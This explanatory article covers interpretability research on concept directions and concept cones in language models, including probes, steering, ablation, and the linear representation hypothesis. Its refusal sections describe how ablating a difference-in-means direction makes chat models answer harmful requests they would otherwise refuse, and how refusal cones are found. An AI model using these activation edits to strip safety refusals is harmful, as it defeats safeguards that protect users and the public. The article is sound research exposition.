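# Concept Cones and Single Directions in Language Model Interpretability

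## What does it mean for a model to represent a concept as a direction?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what a neural network computes between its input and its output. A large language model turns every piece of text into long lists of numbers, and researchers look in those lists for patterns that go with a concept such as truth, sentiment or refusal (the model declining a request). Many of them describe such a pattern as a direction, meaning that the numbers shift one way when the concept is present and the opposite way when it is absent, and that pushing the numbers along that line changes what the model writes. The assumption that models encode concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Since 2025 some researchers have searched instead for concept cones, which are sets of directions that all control the same behaviour.

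### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Researchers have used Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, in experiments on cones. It has a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens and gives each token a vector of 3,584 numbers, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026). The model then passes these vectors through 42 layers.

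Gemma is a transformer, like most current language models, and each layer of a transformer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The other part, a small network called an MLP, works on each token's vector by itself. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, write the step for the token at position i as follows, leaving out some technical detail:

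x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

After the last layer, the model converts each vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer only adds to what came before, so each token has a running total that passes through the whole model. Researchers call this total the residual stream, a term from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). We use "activation" to mean the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position for one input. A ten-token sentence in Gemma 2 9B therefore gives 420 activations, one for each token at each of the 42 layers.

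Two numbers specify a point on a map, three specify a point in a room, and 3,584 specify a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but lengths and angles in it follow the same formulas as in a room, so researchers can describe activations geometrically.

Researchers also have to choose which token's activation to study. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can draw on the entire input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) therefore studied true and false statements using the activation at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence.

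### Angles in a space of thousands of dimensions

A direction is a vector of length 1 that researchers take to represent a concept. The dot product of a direction r and an activation x, written r·x, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Because r has length 1, the dot product equals the component of x along r, which is how far x extends in that direction. The cosine of the angle between any two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, −1 for vectors that point in opposite ways, and 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors).

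Unlike in three dimensions, two directions picked at random in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly orthogonal, as Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) note in their textbook *Mathematics of Data Science*. If we rotate the coordinate system so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between the two is the first entry of the second direction. That direction has length 1, so the squares of its d entries sum to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a typical size of 1/√d and is equally likely to be positive or negative. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) calculates a typical size of 0.051 for 384 dimensions, which puts most random pairs within a few degrees of a right angle. For the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, the typical size is 0.017, or about one degree from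 a right angle.

Whether a reported cosine is large therefore depends on the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, a cosine of 0.2 between two random directions would be nothing unusual, since the typical value is 0.58. In Gemma 2 9B, 0.2 is twelve times the typical value, so two concept directions with that cosine very probably have something in common. A cosine near zero is what chance alone would produce, so finding that two directions are orthogonal tells us little about either. A space of 3,584 dimensions holds at most 3,584 mutually orthogonal directions, but it holds vastly more that are nearly orthogonal.

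### How to find a direction

The oldest method is to train a linear probe. A researcher collects activations x from texts with and without the concept, labels them 1 or 0, and fits a list of weights w so that σ(w·x) is close to the label, where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The direction is w rescaled to length 1. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses this kind of probe, known as logistic regression.

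Computing a difference in means requires no training. The researcher averages the model's activations on examples with the concept and subtracts the average on examples without it. Marks and Tegmark did this with true and false statements, and Wollschläger and colleagues did it with harmful and harmless requests.

Gradient descent starts instead from the behaviour that the researcher wants to produce. Wollschläger and colleagues begin with a random vector and keep the model's weights fixed. They run the model with the vector added to its activations, and again with the vector's component removed, and compute an error that measures how far the output is from the target (for instance, a refusal of a harmless request). They then calculate how the error would change with each entry of the vector, move the vector a small step in the direction that lowers the error, rescale it to length 1 and repeat.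 The resulting direction produces the target behaviour because the procedure selects for that. The procedure doesn't require activations on ordinary text to differ along this direction, and the same is true of cones, which researchers find in the same way.

In all of these methods, the researcher names one concept in advance and looks for its direction. A sparse autoencoder instead learns many unlabelled directions at once. It is a separate network that turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, one per entry in the list. Researchers check which texts make a given entry nonzero, and they can merge several directions into one, as *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) does to steer a model towards a target behaviour.

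### Adding and removing a direction

Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs:

x′ = x + αr

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. Directional ablation removes whatever component the activation has along r:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

The dot product of this result with r is r·x − r·x = 0, so ablation leaves no component along r. Researchers usually steer at a single layer but ablate at every layer, in both cases at all token positions. If they ablated at only one layer, later layers could write the component back. It makes sense to follow one direction through many layers because all of them add to the same stream, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (2025) also notes.

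A small example with invented numbers shows both operations. Suppose the residual stream had three dimensions instead of 3,584, and four statements gave these activations:

| Statement | Activation | Component along r |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (5, 4, 1) | 6.2 |
| Lima is in Peru (true) | (3, 6, 3) | 6.6 |
| Paris is in Peru (false) | (2, 0, 1) | 1.2 |
| Lima is in France (false) | (0, 2, 3) | 1.6 |

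The average activation is (4, 5, 2) for the true statements and (1, 1, 2) for the false ones. Dividing their difference, (3, 4, 0), by its length, 5, gives the direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third number depends on the city (1 for Paris, 3 for Lima) and cancels because both classes contain both cities equally often. The last column of the table gives r·x for each statement. Any threshold between 1.6 and 6.2 separates true from false.

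Steering "Lima is in France" with α = 5 changes its activation to (0, 2, 3) + (3, 4, 0) = (3, 6, 3), exactly the activation of "Lima is in Peru". Every later layer now processes the false statement as if it were true, and nothing else about the statement has changed. This is the hoped-for effect of steering, though real activations never line up so neatly. Ablating r from "Paris is in France" subtracts 6.2 times r and leaves (1.28, −0.96, 1). The component along r is now 0, and the number for the city is still 1.

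Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, run this test on real models. They ask a model to answer "Yes" or "No" to short factual statements. If their direction represents truth, adding it should turn the "No" on a false statement into a "Yes", and ablating it should turn the "Yes" on a true statement into a "No".

The example also shows a weakness of ablation. Ablation sets the component along r to zero, but the false statements averaged 1.4, so it overshoots slightly. If the true statements had averaged 106.4 along r and the false ones 101.4, the difference in means would be the same, but setting the component to zero would move the activation far outside the range the later layers normally receive. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises this objection in general terms and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after ablation.

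An intervention that turns all output into nonsense will also flip many answers, so researchers need to measure side effects. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for the next token without the intervention, p, and with it, q. It is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all tokens in the vocabulary, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. Yu and colleagues compute it over 30 tokens of the model's answers to everyday instructions unrelated to true and false statements.

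### Reading a concept is not the same as changing behaviour through it

A probe that detects truth in a model's activations shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls probing correlational for this reason, and steering and ablation exist largely to test whether the model does use the information. The evidence suggests that the best direction for reading a concept is not the best one for changing it.

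Marks and Tegmark derived directions from statements about cities and used them to intervene on a model as it processed statements about the meaning of Spanish words. They scored each intervention so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true with as much confidence as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from logistic regression scored 0.13 and the difference-in-means direction scored 0.77, though the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. In the reverse test, which tried to make the model label true statements false, they scored 0.19 and 0.90. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the gap in the first test mostly closed (0.55 for logistic regression and 0.58 for difference in means), and logistic regression scored slightly higher in the reverse test.

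The toy example shows how such a gap can arise. Along r, the statements about Lima score 0.4 higher than those about Paris, whether they are true or not. A trained probe can cancel this difference by using the third number, which tracks the city. With weights (0.6, 0.8, −0.2), both true statements score 6.0 and both false ones 1.0, so the probe separates true from false more cleanly than r does. But adding five times these weights to "Lima is in France" gives (3, 6, 2), so the same third weight that corrects the probe's scores also moves the city number halfway from Lima to Paris.

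Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, measured this trade-off on three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a continuous series of directions,

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻),

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two class averages, Σ describes how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a probe that corrects heavily for that variation, while a very large λ gives back the plain difference in means. They compared the steering effects of all these directions at the same KL divergence on neutral text, so that no direction could win just by disturbing the model more. The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98% of the time, and the difference in means managed only 60 to 89%. For steering the order turned around. On truthfulness, the best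 probe had only 21 to 64% of the effect of the difference in means. On sentiment the contrast was much weaker, and the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, so the size of the gap clearly depends on the concept.

Steering along the difference in means sometimes fails too. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that a nonlinear classifier can find in the activations but that steering this way does not affect, because the direction does not line up with the model's final conversion of vectors into token scores.

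A successful intervention does not by itself show that a direction represents the concept on the researcher's label. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) treats steering and ablation as tests of whether a direction is relevant, without claiming that it causes refusal. An experiment by Marks and Tegmark shows that flipped answers alone cannot distinguish a direction for truth from one for plausibility. They computed a difference in means from text that made no factual claims and differed only in whether its last token was likely or unlikely. In LLaMA-2-13B, this direction made false statements look true with a score of 0.70, almost as high as the 0.77 for the direction from statements about cities. They suspect that it worked because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements.

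## Why do researchers think that one direction can be enough?

Results like these are hard to combine, partly because researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several different claims. Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, called the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and said he had soon stopped asking whether it was true and started asking what it meant. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method.

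### Four claims under one name

A researcher who says that a model represents truth as a direction may mean any of four things:

- A linear probe can read the concept from the activations.
- Adding a vector can change the concept. After steering along r, the model behaves as if the concept had changed and everything else had stayed the same.
- The concept has one dimension. Once the component along r is gone, nothing in the rest of the activation has to do with the concept.
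- The direction is unique. Apart from small errors in estimating r, no other direction does the same job.

Some of these claims can be true when others are false. Suppose a model stored two separate signals for truth along two orthogonal directions, and its later layers produced the answer "true" whenever either signal was strong. A probe could read truth from the activations, and steering along either direction would change the answer, but truth would have two dimensions and no unique direction. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, also treat the hypothesis as a family of claims and point out that a linear feature can occupy a plane or a larger subspace instead of a line.

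Researchers also differ over how many concepts the hypothesis applies to. In the strong version, which Lee and colleagues take from Smith (2024), every feature that a network uses is a direction. Some findings already count against this. For example, certain models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, in which only some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features.

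Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for every claim, and to state whether the claim concerns the information in the activation or the model's use of it. A small change in how the feature is defined can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. The probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with 62 to 75% accuracy, and "my piece" from "your piece" with 99% accuracy.

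### A formal version for the model's last step

The idea that concepts are directions predates today's models. In 2013, researchers noticed that a language model's vectors for "king" and "queen" differed by about the same amount, and in the same direction, as its vectors for "man" and "woman". This pattern never held for every analogy. According to Lee and colleagues, a set of word vectors called GloVe solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

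Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, turned the claims about reading and changing into theorems. Let λ be the activation after the last layer, and let γ(y) be the vector that the model stores for each possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), so the odds between two words depend only on the difference between their vectors:

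log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

Park and colleagues define a concept W through pairs of words that differ only in W, such as (king, queen) and (man, woman). The concept has a linear representation if the differences for all these pairs are positive multiples of one vector, γ_W. (They call the set of positive multiples of a vector its "cone", but this is a single ray, unrelated to concept cones.) The log odds for every pair then equal λ·γ_W times a positive number, so a linear probe with weights γ_W reads the concept. We call such a vector a read-out direction because it describes how the rest of the model responds to an activation. Activations need not vary along this direction from one input to the next.

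Changing the concept takes a second vector, λ_W, which a researcher adds to λ. Adding c times λ_W raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by c times λ_W·γ_W, again up to a positive factor. It should also leave alone every concept Z that can vary independently of W. Language is one such concept, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. Park and colleagues call W and Z causally separable, and their conditions on the steering vector are

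λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0 for every such Z.

In this theory, the steering direction is unique only because it must leave other concepts unchanged. Any vector at less than 90 degrees to γ_W makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", and half of all directions meet that condition, so the change in the target behaviour alone cannot identify a single direction. In a space of d dimensions, it takes d − 1 other concepts with independent read-out directions to narrow the choice to a single line.

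### Why the usual angles may be the wrong ones

A concept now has one vector for reading it and another for changing it. Park and colleagues asked whether these could be the same vector if angles were measured differently. Researchers normally measure angles with the Euclidean inner product, which is the ordinary dot product, but the model's training gives no reason to prefer it. If we replace every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, where A is any invertible matrix, all the products λ·γ(y) stay the same. The model therefore makes exactly the same predictions, but the angles between the word vectors can change.

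A two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose the read-out directions are γ_W = (1, 0) and γ_Z = (0, 1), which are orthogonal, and A maps (a, b) to (a + b, b). The read-out directions become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.71). An activation of (2, 3) becomes (2, 1), and its dot products with the two read-out directions are still 2 and 3, so the predictions don't change.

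Park and colleagues therefore chose an inner product by its meaning. They call an inner product causal if causally separable concepts are orthogonal under it. To find one, they assumed that a randomly chosen word's value on one concept tells us nothing about its value on a separable concept. For instance, knowing that a word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

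⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) describes how the word vectors vary over the whole vocabulary. The steering vector then follows from the read-out direction as λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W. The assumption doesn't lead to this formula alone: it leaves d numbers free, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing them.

Sadeghi and Becker also used an inverse covariance in their series of probes, but to turn a difference between activations, which is good for steering, into a probe. Park and colleagues do the reverse, turning a difference between word vectors, which is already a probe, into a steering vector. Yao and colleagues make the general point that probes and steering vectors are different kinds of object that have the same number of entries. If a change of coordinates turns each activation x into Ax, a steering vector v becomes Av, while a probe w has to become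 (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings. The cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore means little without a justified inner product.

### Tests on word pairs

Park and colleagues tested their version on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts. Of these, 22 came from the larger of the two analogy tests, four were pairs of languages, and one was the contrast between common and uncommon words. For each concept, they averaged the differences over all word pairs but one, then checked whether the remaining pair pointed the same way. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the remaining pairs aligned with the average much better than random pairs of words did.

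They also built steering vectors from the formula above. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". As they added larger multiples of the male-to-female vector, "queen" became the most likely word and "king" dropped out of the top five. Across a set of similar contexts, adding the same vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" and left the odds of "King" over "king" unchanged, as the theory predicts.

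Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that such orthogonality appears "practically everywhere", including where it should not. The same objection applies to *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, in which Park, Choe and colleagues extended the theory to features without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. The exceptions are harder to attribute to chance, because related concepts, such as the ten that concern verbs, had visibly larger inner products with one another.

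A larger limitation is that the theorems cover only the activation after the last layer. Researchers mostly steer in the middle layers, where Lee and colleagues note that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure. The theorems don't apply to those layers, and nobody has yet explained why the evidence is best there.

### Reasons to expect directions inside the model

For the middle layers, researchers rely on a less formal argument about how a transformer reads and writes. Each layer begins by multiplying the activation by matrices, and each row of a matrix produces one dot product. A single row is therefore enough to pick up a concept that lies along a direction. A layer can record a concept just as simply, by adding a multiple of a vector to the residual stream. For any matrix M,

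M(x + αr) = Mx + αMr,

so the concept contributes the same amount, αMr, whatever else the activation contains. (Real models also rescale activations before each layer reads them, which makes this approximate.)

This lets the model use directions with little computation, but doesn't force it to. The MLP in each layer applies a nonlinear function after its first matrix, so it can decode more complicated arrangements too. The argument that models use directions because they need little computation is largely speculative, according to Lee and colleagues, who trace it to Henighan and Olah (2023).

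There is an obvious objection: a model surely knows more concepts than it has dimensions. The usual reply is superposition, an idea that Elhage and colleagues set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Each activation is a sum of feature directions rᵢ, each with its own strength aᵢ, plus a constant vector b:

x = b + a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + …

These directions can outnumber the dimensions as long as they need only be nearly orthogonal. Leaving b aside, a probe along r₁ then returns

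r₁·x = a₁ + a₂(r₁·r₂) + a₃(r₁·r₃) + …

Everything after a₁ is interference from other features. If 50 other features with random directions are active in a space of 3,584 dimensions, each with strength 1, their contributions partly cancel and typically add up to √(50/3,584), or 0.12, which is small compared with a signal of 1. If 3,584 other features were active at once, the interference would be as large as the signal. Because interference depends on how many features are active together, a model can store a very large number of them as long as each is sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

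Superposition resolves the objection about capacity, but it assumes that features add up, so it cannot prove that they do. The sum alone also doesn't determine which directions are the real ones, because we can mix the directions with any invertible matrix and adjust the strengths with its inverse without changing any activation. Requiring sparsity narrows the options but generally leaves some ambiguity, as Yao and colleagues note.

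Training may also favour representing concepts as directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a theoretical argument that learning to predict the next token promotes linear structure, though again only at the last layer. The training data seem to matter as well. Merullo and colleagues (2025), whose work Lee and colleagues summarise, found that a linear formula links a country to its capital in GPT-J and OLMo 7B but fails to link a company to its CEO. Linear relations tended to appear where the two names often occurred together in the training data, but it is still unclear whether frequency is the cause.

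### Truth

Marks and Tegmark made one of the most thorough early cases for a single direction. They wrote simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, including negated versions, and added more varied statements from earlier studies. To find where a model stores whether a statement is true, they gave it a prompt ending in the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, then replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from a true version about Toronto. Some of these replacements changed the model's answer, including those at the end of the statement, and they went on to study the activations there.

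Next they trained probes on one topic and tested them on others. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified the statements about Spanish words with over 95% accuracy, regardless of the training method. Number comparisons and Spanish translations have almost nothing in common on the surface, so the probes must have learned something fairly general.

Marks and Tegmark also ruled out plausibility as the whole explanation for what their truth probes read. In negated statements, the likely continuation is often false. For example, a model predicts "France" after "Paris is not in". The correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish words. Probes they trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets like these, so the truth probes must detect something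 besides plausibility.

The evidence for a single truth direction was weaker in smaller models and earlier layers. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y". In the 70B model, they separated in the same direction. At layer 12 of the 13B model, statements about cities and their negations separated along roughly orthogonal lines, which became more closely aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model has a second feature for close association, such as that between Beijing and China, which correlates positively with truth in plain statements and negatively in negated ones. On this view, a single truth direction exists only in models and layers that represent something as abstract as truth.

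These results don't show that the direction is unique. In LLaMA-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark computed a difference-in-means direction from each of five training sets, one of which was the likely and unlikely text. All five directions made false statements about Spanish words look true, with scores between 0.58 and 0.81. Unless the five directions are nearly parallel, more than one direction has this effect.

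### Refusal

The best-known result for a single direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference in means at every layer and at each token between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. They then used another 32 instructions of each kind to choose one vector per model. The vector had to prevent refusals when ablated, cause them when added, and otherwise change the model's behaviour as little as possible.

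Arditi and colleagues tested ablation on 100 new harmful instructions. They identified refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and used a separate model to judge whether the answers were unsafe. The models refused nearly all of these requests without intervention, but with ablation they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. The researchers also tested the opposite intervention, adding the vector at the layer it came from while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those too.

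Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Other such directions could still exist, because more than one direction can meet each condition. They picked the best of many candidates, and their procedure doesn't require the others to fail. They call their work "more of an existence proof" and add that the direction might represent something like harm or danger instead of refusal.

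Yao and colleagues point out that ablation depends only on the line through the vector, so the vector's length and sign make no difference, whereas both matter for addition. The two experiments therefore support different claims even though they use the same vector. Ablation supports a claim about a line, and addition supports one about a displacement of a particular size.

### Emotions and other recent work

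Work since 2025 has extended these methods to more concepts and newer models. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists results on concepts including political perspective, sycophancy, hallucination and pessimism. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for emotions in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Researchers started with 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word about a character who feels that emotion. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed the directions along which emotionally neutral text varies most. The resulting vectors responded to situations that imply an emotion without naming it. They also responded differently to prompts with nearly the same wording but different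 meanings, such as a user reporting that they took a safe or a dangerous dose of a painkiller.

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between the activities in every ordered pair from a list of 64. They turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74). The researchers then steered on half of the activities, using vectors half as long as an average activation. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors they tried, those that correlated more positively with the model's preferences also tended to raise scores more when used for steering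 (a correlation of 0.85).

In this study, the vectors that best predicted preferences also changed them most, unlike the truth probes that detected truth well but steered the model badly. But all 35 vectors were differences in means, so the result doesn't show that this method finds better directions than another. Each vector measures how one emotion differs from the average of the rest, so a different list of emotions would give somewhat different vectors. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the first part of the study on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and again found emotion vectors that responded to implied emotions and correlated with preferences.

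Few studies check whether anything is left over once a direction is accounted for. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) does so for an unusual behaviour, in which Gemma 3 27B reports that someone is steering it. The researchers told the model that they might inject a thought, added a vector for one of 500 concepts such as bread, and asked whether it detected anything. The model reported some concepts often and others rarely. If one direction explained the difference, exchanging only the component along that direction should turn each group into the other. The researchers used the difference in means between the two groups of vectors:

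| | Often reported concepts | Rarely reported concepts |
|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| Component along the direction exchanged | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| Everything else exchanged | 44.4% | 32.8% |

The direction mattered about as much as everything else combined. In a further test, the researchers steered the model with the difference between two often reported concepts, and then with the opposite vector. Both vectors triggered a report in 23.3% of pairs. This could not happen if reports simply became more likely as the component along one direction grew, because opposite vectors have opposite components.

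Sentiment is a simpler case. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) pooled activations from 100 pairs of positive and negative sentences and found the ten directions that carried the most signal. In two Gemma 2 models, these ten together contained at least 95% of the difference in means. Steering with the whole subspace worked at least as well as adding a vector in layers where the subspace had many dimensions, and it produced garbled output far less often (13% against 58%). This suggests that a single direction leaves out something useful for steering. It doesn't suggest that sentiment itself has ten dimensions, since the subspace also holds style and context, as Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues acknowledge.

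### Which claims the experiments test

| Experiment | Can a probe read it? | Can a vector change it? | Does it have one dimension? | Is the direction unique? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, word pairs | Tested | Tested | Tested for differences between word vectors | True by definition |
| Marks and Tegmark, truth | Tested | Tested | Partly, by comparing datasets | Not tested |
| Arditi and colleagues, refusal | Not the aim | Tested | Partly, by removing one line | Not tested |
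| Sofroniew and colleagues, emotions | Tested | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, reports of steering | Tested | Tested | Tested, and one was not enough | Not tested |
| Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, sentiment | Tested | Tested with a subspace | Partly, by steering with more | Not tested |

There is strong evidence, across many concepts and models, that one direction can be enough to read a concept or change a behaviour. This evidence doesn't establish that the direction is unique. Computing a difference in means gives exactly one vector for each dataset, layer and token position, however many others would have worked. To test uniqueness, researchers have to look for other directions with the same effect.

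## How does a concept cone differ from a single direction?

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for other directions that control refusal and whose mixtures all control it too. Such directions and their mixtures form a cone, which they call a concept cone because every direction in it corresponds to the same concept.

### The definition

A concept cone starts from N basis vectors b₁, …, b_N. They are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two of them are at right angles. The cone consists of every vector

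r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no coefficient λᵢ is negative and at least one is positive. N is the cone's dimension. A two-dimensional cone is a quarter of a plane, bounded by b₁ and b₂. A three-dimensional one looks like the corner of a room, with the basis vectors along the three edges that meet there. Mathematicians use "cone" for any set that contains all positive multiples of its members, so it doesn't have to be round.

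Wollschläger and colleagues rule out negative coefficients because these could introduce opposing effects. If adding b₁ makes refusal more likely, subtracting it should make refusal less likely. They require the basis directions to be at right angles so that the search can't return the same direction several times. The cone extends infinitely, but very large additions break the model, which limits the size of the coefficients in practice.

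For example, let b₁ = (1, 0, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0). The direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is in their cone. The direction (0.6, −0.8, 0) is in the same plane but outside the cone, because its second coefficient is negative.

### What every direction in the cone has to do

Every member of a refusal cone must have two properties:

- Monotonic scaling: when a researcher adds αr to the activations, the probability that the model refuses goes up as α goes up.
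- Surgical ablation: when a researcher ablates r, the model answers harmful requests that it used to refuse, and it still behaves normally on harmless ones.

Neither property has a set threshold, so researchers have to decide how many answers must change before a direction counts. The largest cone they can report depends on that decision.

Having both properties is a stricter requirement than having either one. Suppose harmful requests have a component of 5 along both b₁ and b₂, and harmless requests have 0 along both. If a model refuses when either component exceeds 4, steering along b₁ with α = 5 makes it refuse harmless requests, but ablating b₁ doesn't stop it from refusing harmful ones, because the component along b₂ is still 5. If a model refuses only when both components exceed 4, ablating b₁ stops the refusals, but steering along b₁ doesn't make the model refuse harmless requests.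 b₁ couldn't belong to a concept cone in either model. The directions in a cone therefore can't simply be backups for one another, since ablating any one of them stops the behaviour even though the components at right angles to it remain.

Yu and colleagues adapt both properties to truth. In their test with "Yes" and "No" answers, more answers should flip as α grows. They describe monotonic scaling as the model becoming more truthful, which doesn't quite fit this test, since a false "Yes" is less accurate than the "No" it replaces. Instead, increasing α makes the model more likely to treat a statement as true. They handle side effects separately, through a retain loss during training.

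### Rays, lines, subspaces and lists

A concept cone is easy to confuse with several other sets of vectors:

| Set | Members | Contains both r and −r? | What has to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | Positive multiples of one vector | No | One direction |
| Line | All multiples of one vector | Yes | Ablating one direction |
| Concept cone | Sums of N basis vectors with non-negative coefficients | No | Every member, tested separately |
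| Subspace | Sums of k vectors with any coefficients | Yes | The set as a whole |
| List | A few chosen directions | Only if someone lists both | Each direction on the list |

A ray is the simplest concept cone, with dimension N = 1. Yu and colleagues treat a single direction as a one-dimensional cone and train one at every layer before they try larger cones. Some work on linear representation, including that of Park and colleagues, uses "cone" to mean only a ray. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) also does this, and relates the cone to a score from neuroscience. The score is 1 when a concept shifts the activations along the same ray in every context, and it falls as the shifts diverge. A high score is therefore evidence for a single direction, not for a cone of several dimensions.

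Arditi and colleagues describe refusal using a one-dimensional subspace, which is a line. A line contains −r as well as r, and if adding r makes refusal more likely, adding −r makes it less likely. This doesn't matter for ablation, but it means that a line can't have the monotonic scaling property in both directions. The same argument applies to larger subspaces, so at most half of the directions in any subspace can promote refusal. Yu and colleagues sometimes call their cone a subspace, but their definition includes only the part of the subspace with non-negative coefficients.

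Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, worked with full subspaces. They extracted k directions v₁, …, v_k from the differences between activations on contrasting texts and steered with

x′ = x + α₁v₁ + … + α_k v_k,

where the coefficients can have either sign. They tried many coefficients and layers on a validation set and kept the best setting. A subspace therefore passes their steering test if one combination works well, whereas a concept cone has to work in every combination. This is why the two tests respond differently to extra dimensions. Adding a direction to a subspace gives the researcher more combinations to choose from, but adding a basis vector to a cone creates new members that may fail.

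Wang and colleagues define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that controls it reliably, provided that adding more directions helps little. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one, two, three and five directions. One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests in both models.

This result is compatible with a refusal cone of several dimensions, because steering dimensionality and cone dimension measure different things. Steering dimensionality is the number of directions a researcher has to use together. Cone dimension is the number of orthogonal directions that each work alone and whose mixtures also work. If any one of five directions is enough, the steering dimensionality is one, but the cone may still have five dimensions. Wang and colleagues report that several methods of extracting a direction gave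 comparable control, and they regard this as consistent with the work on cones.

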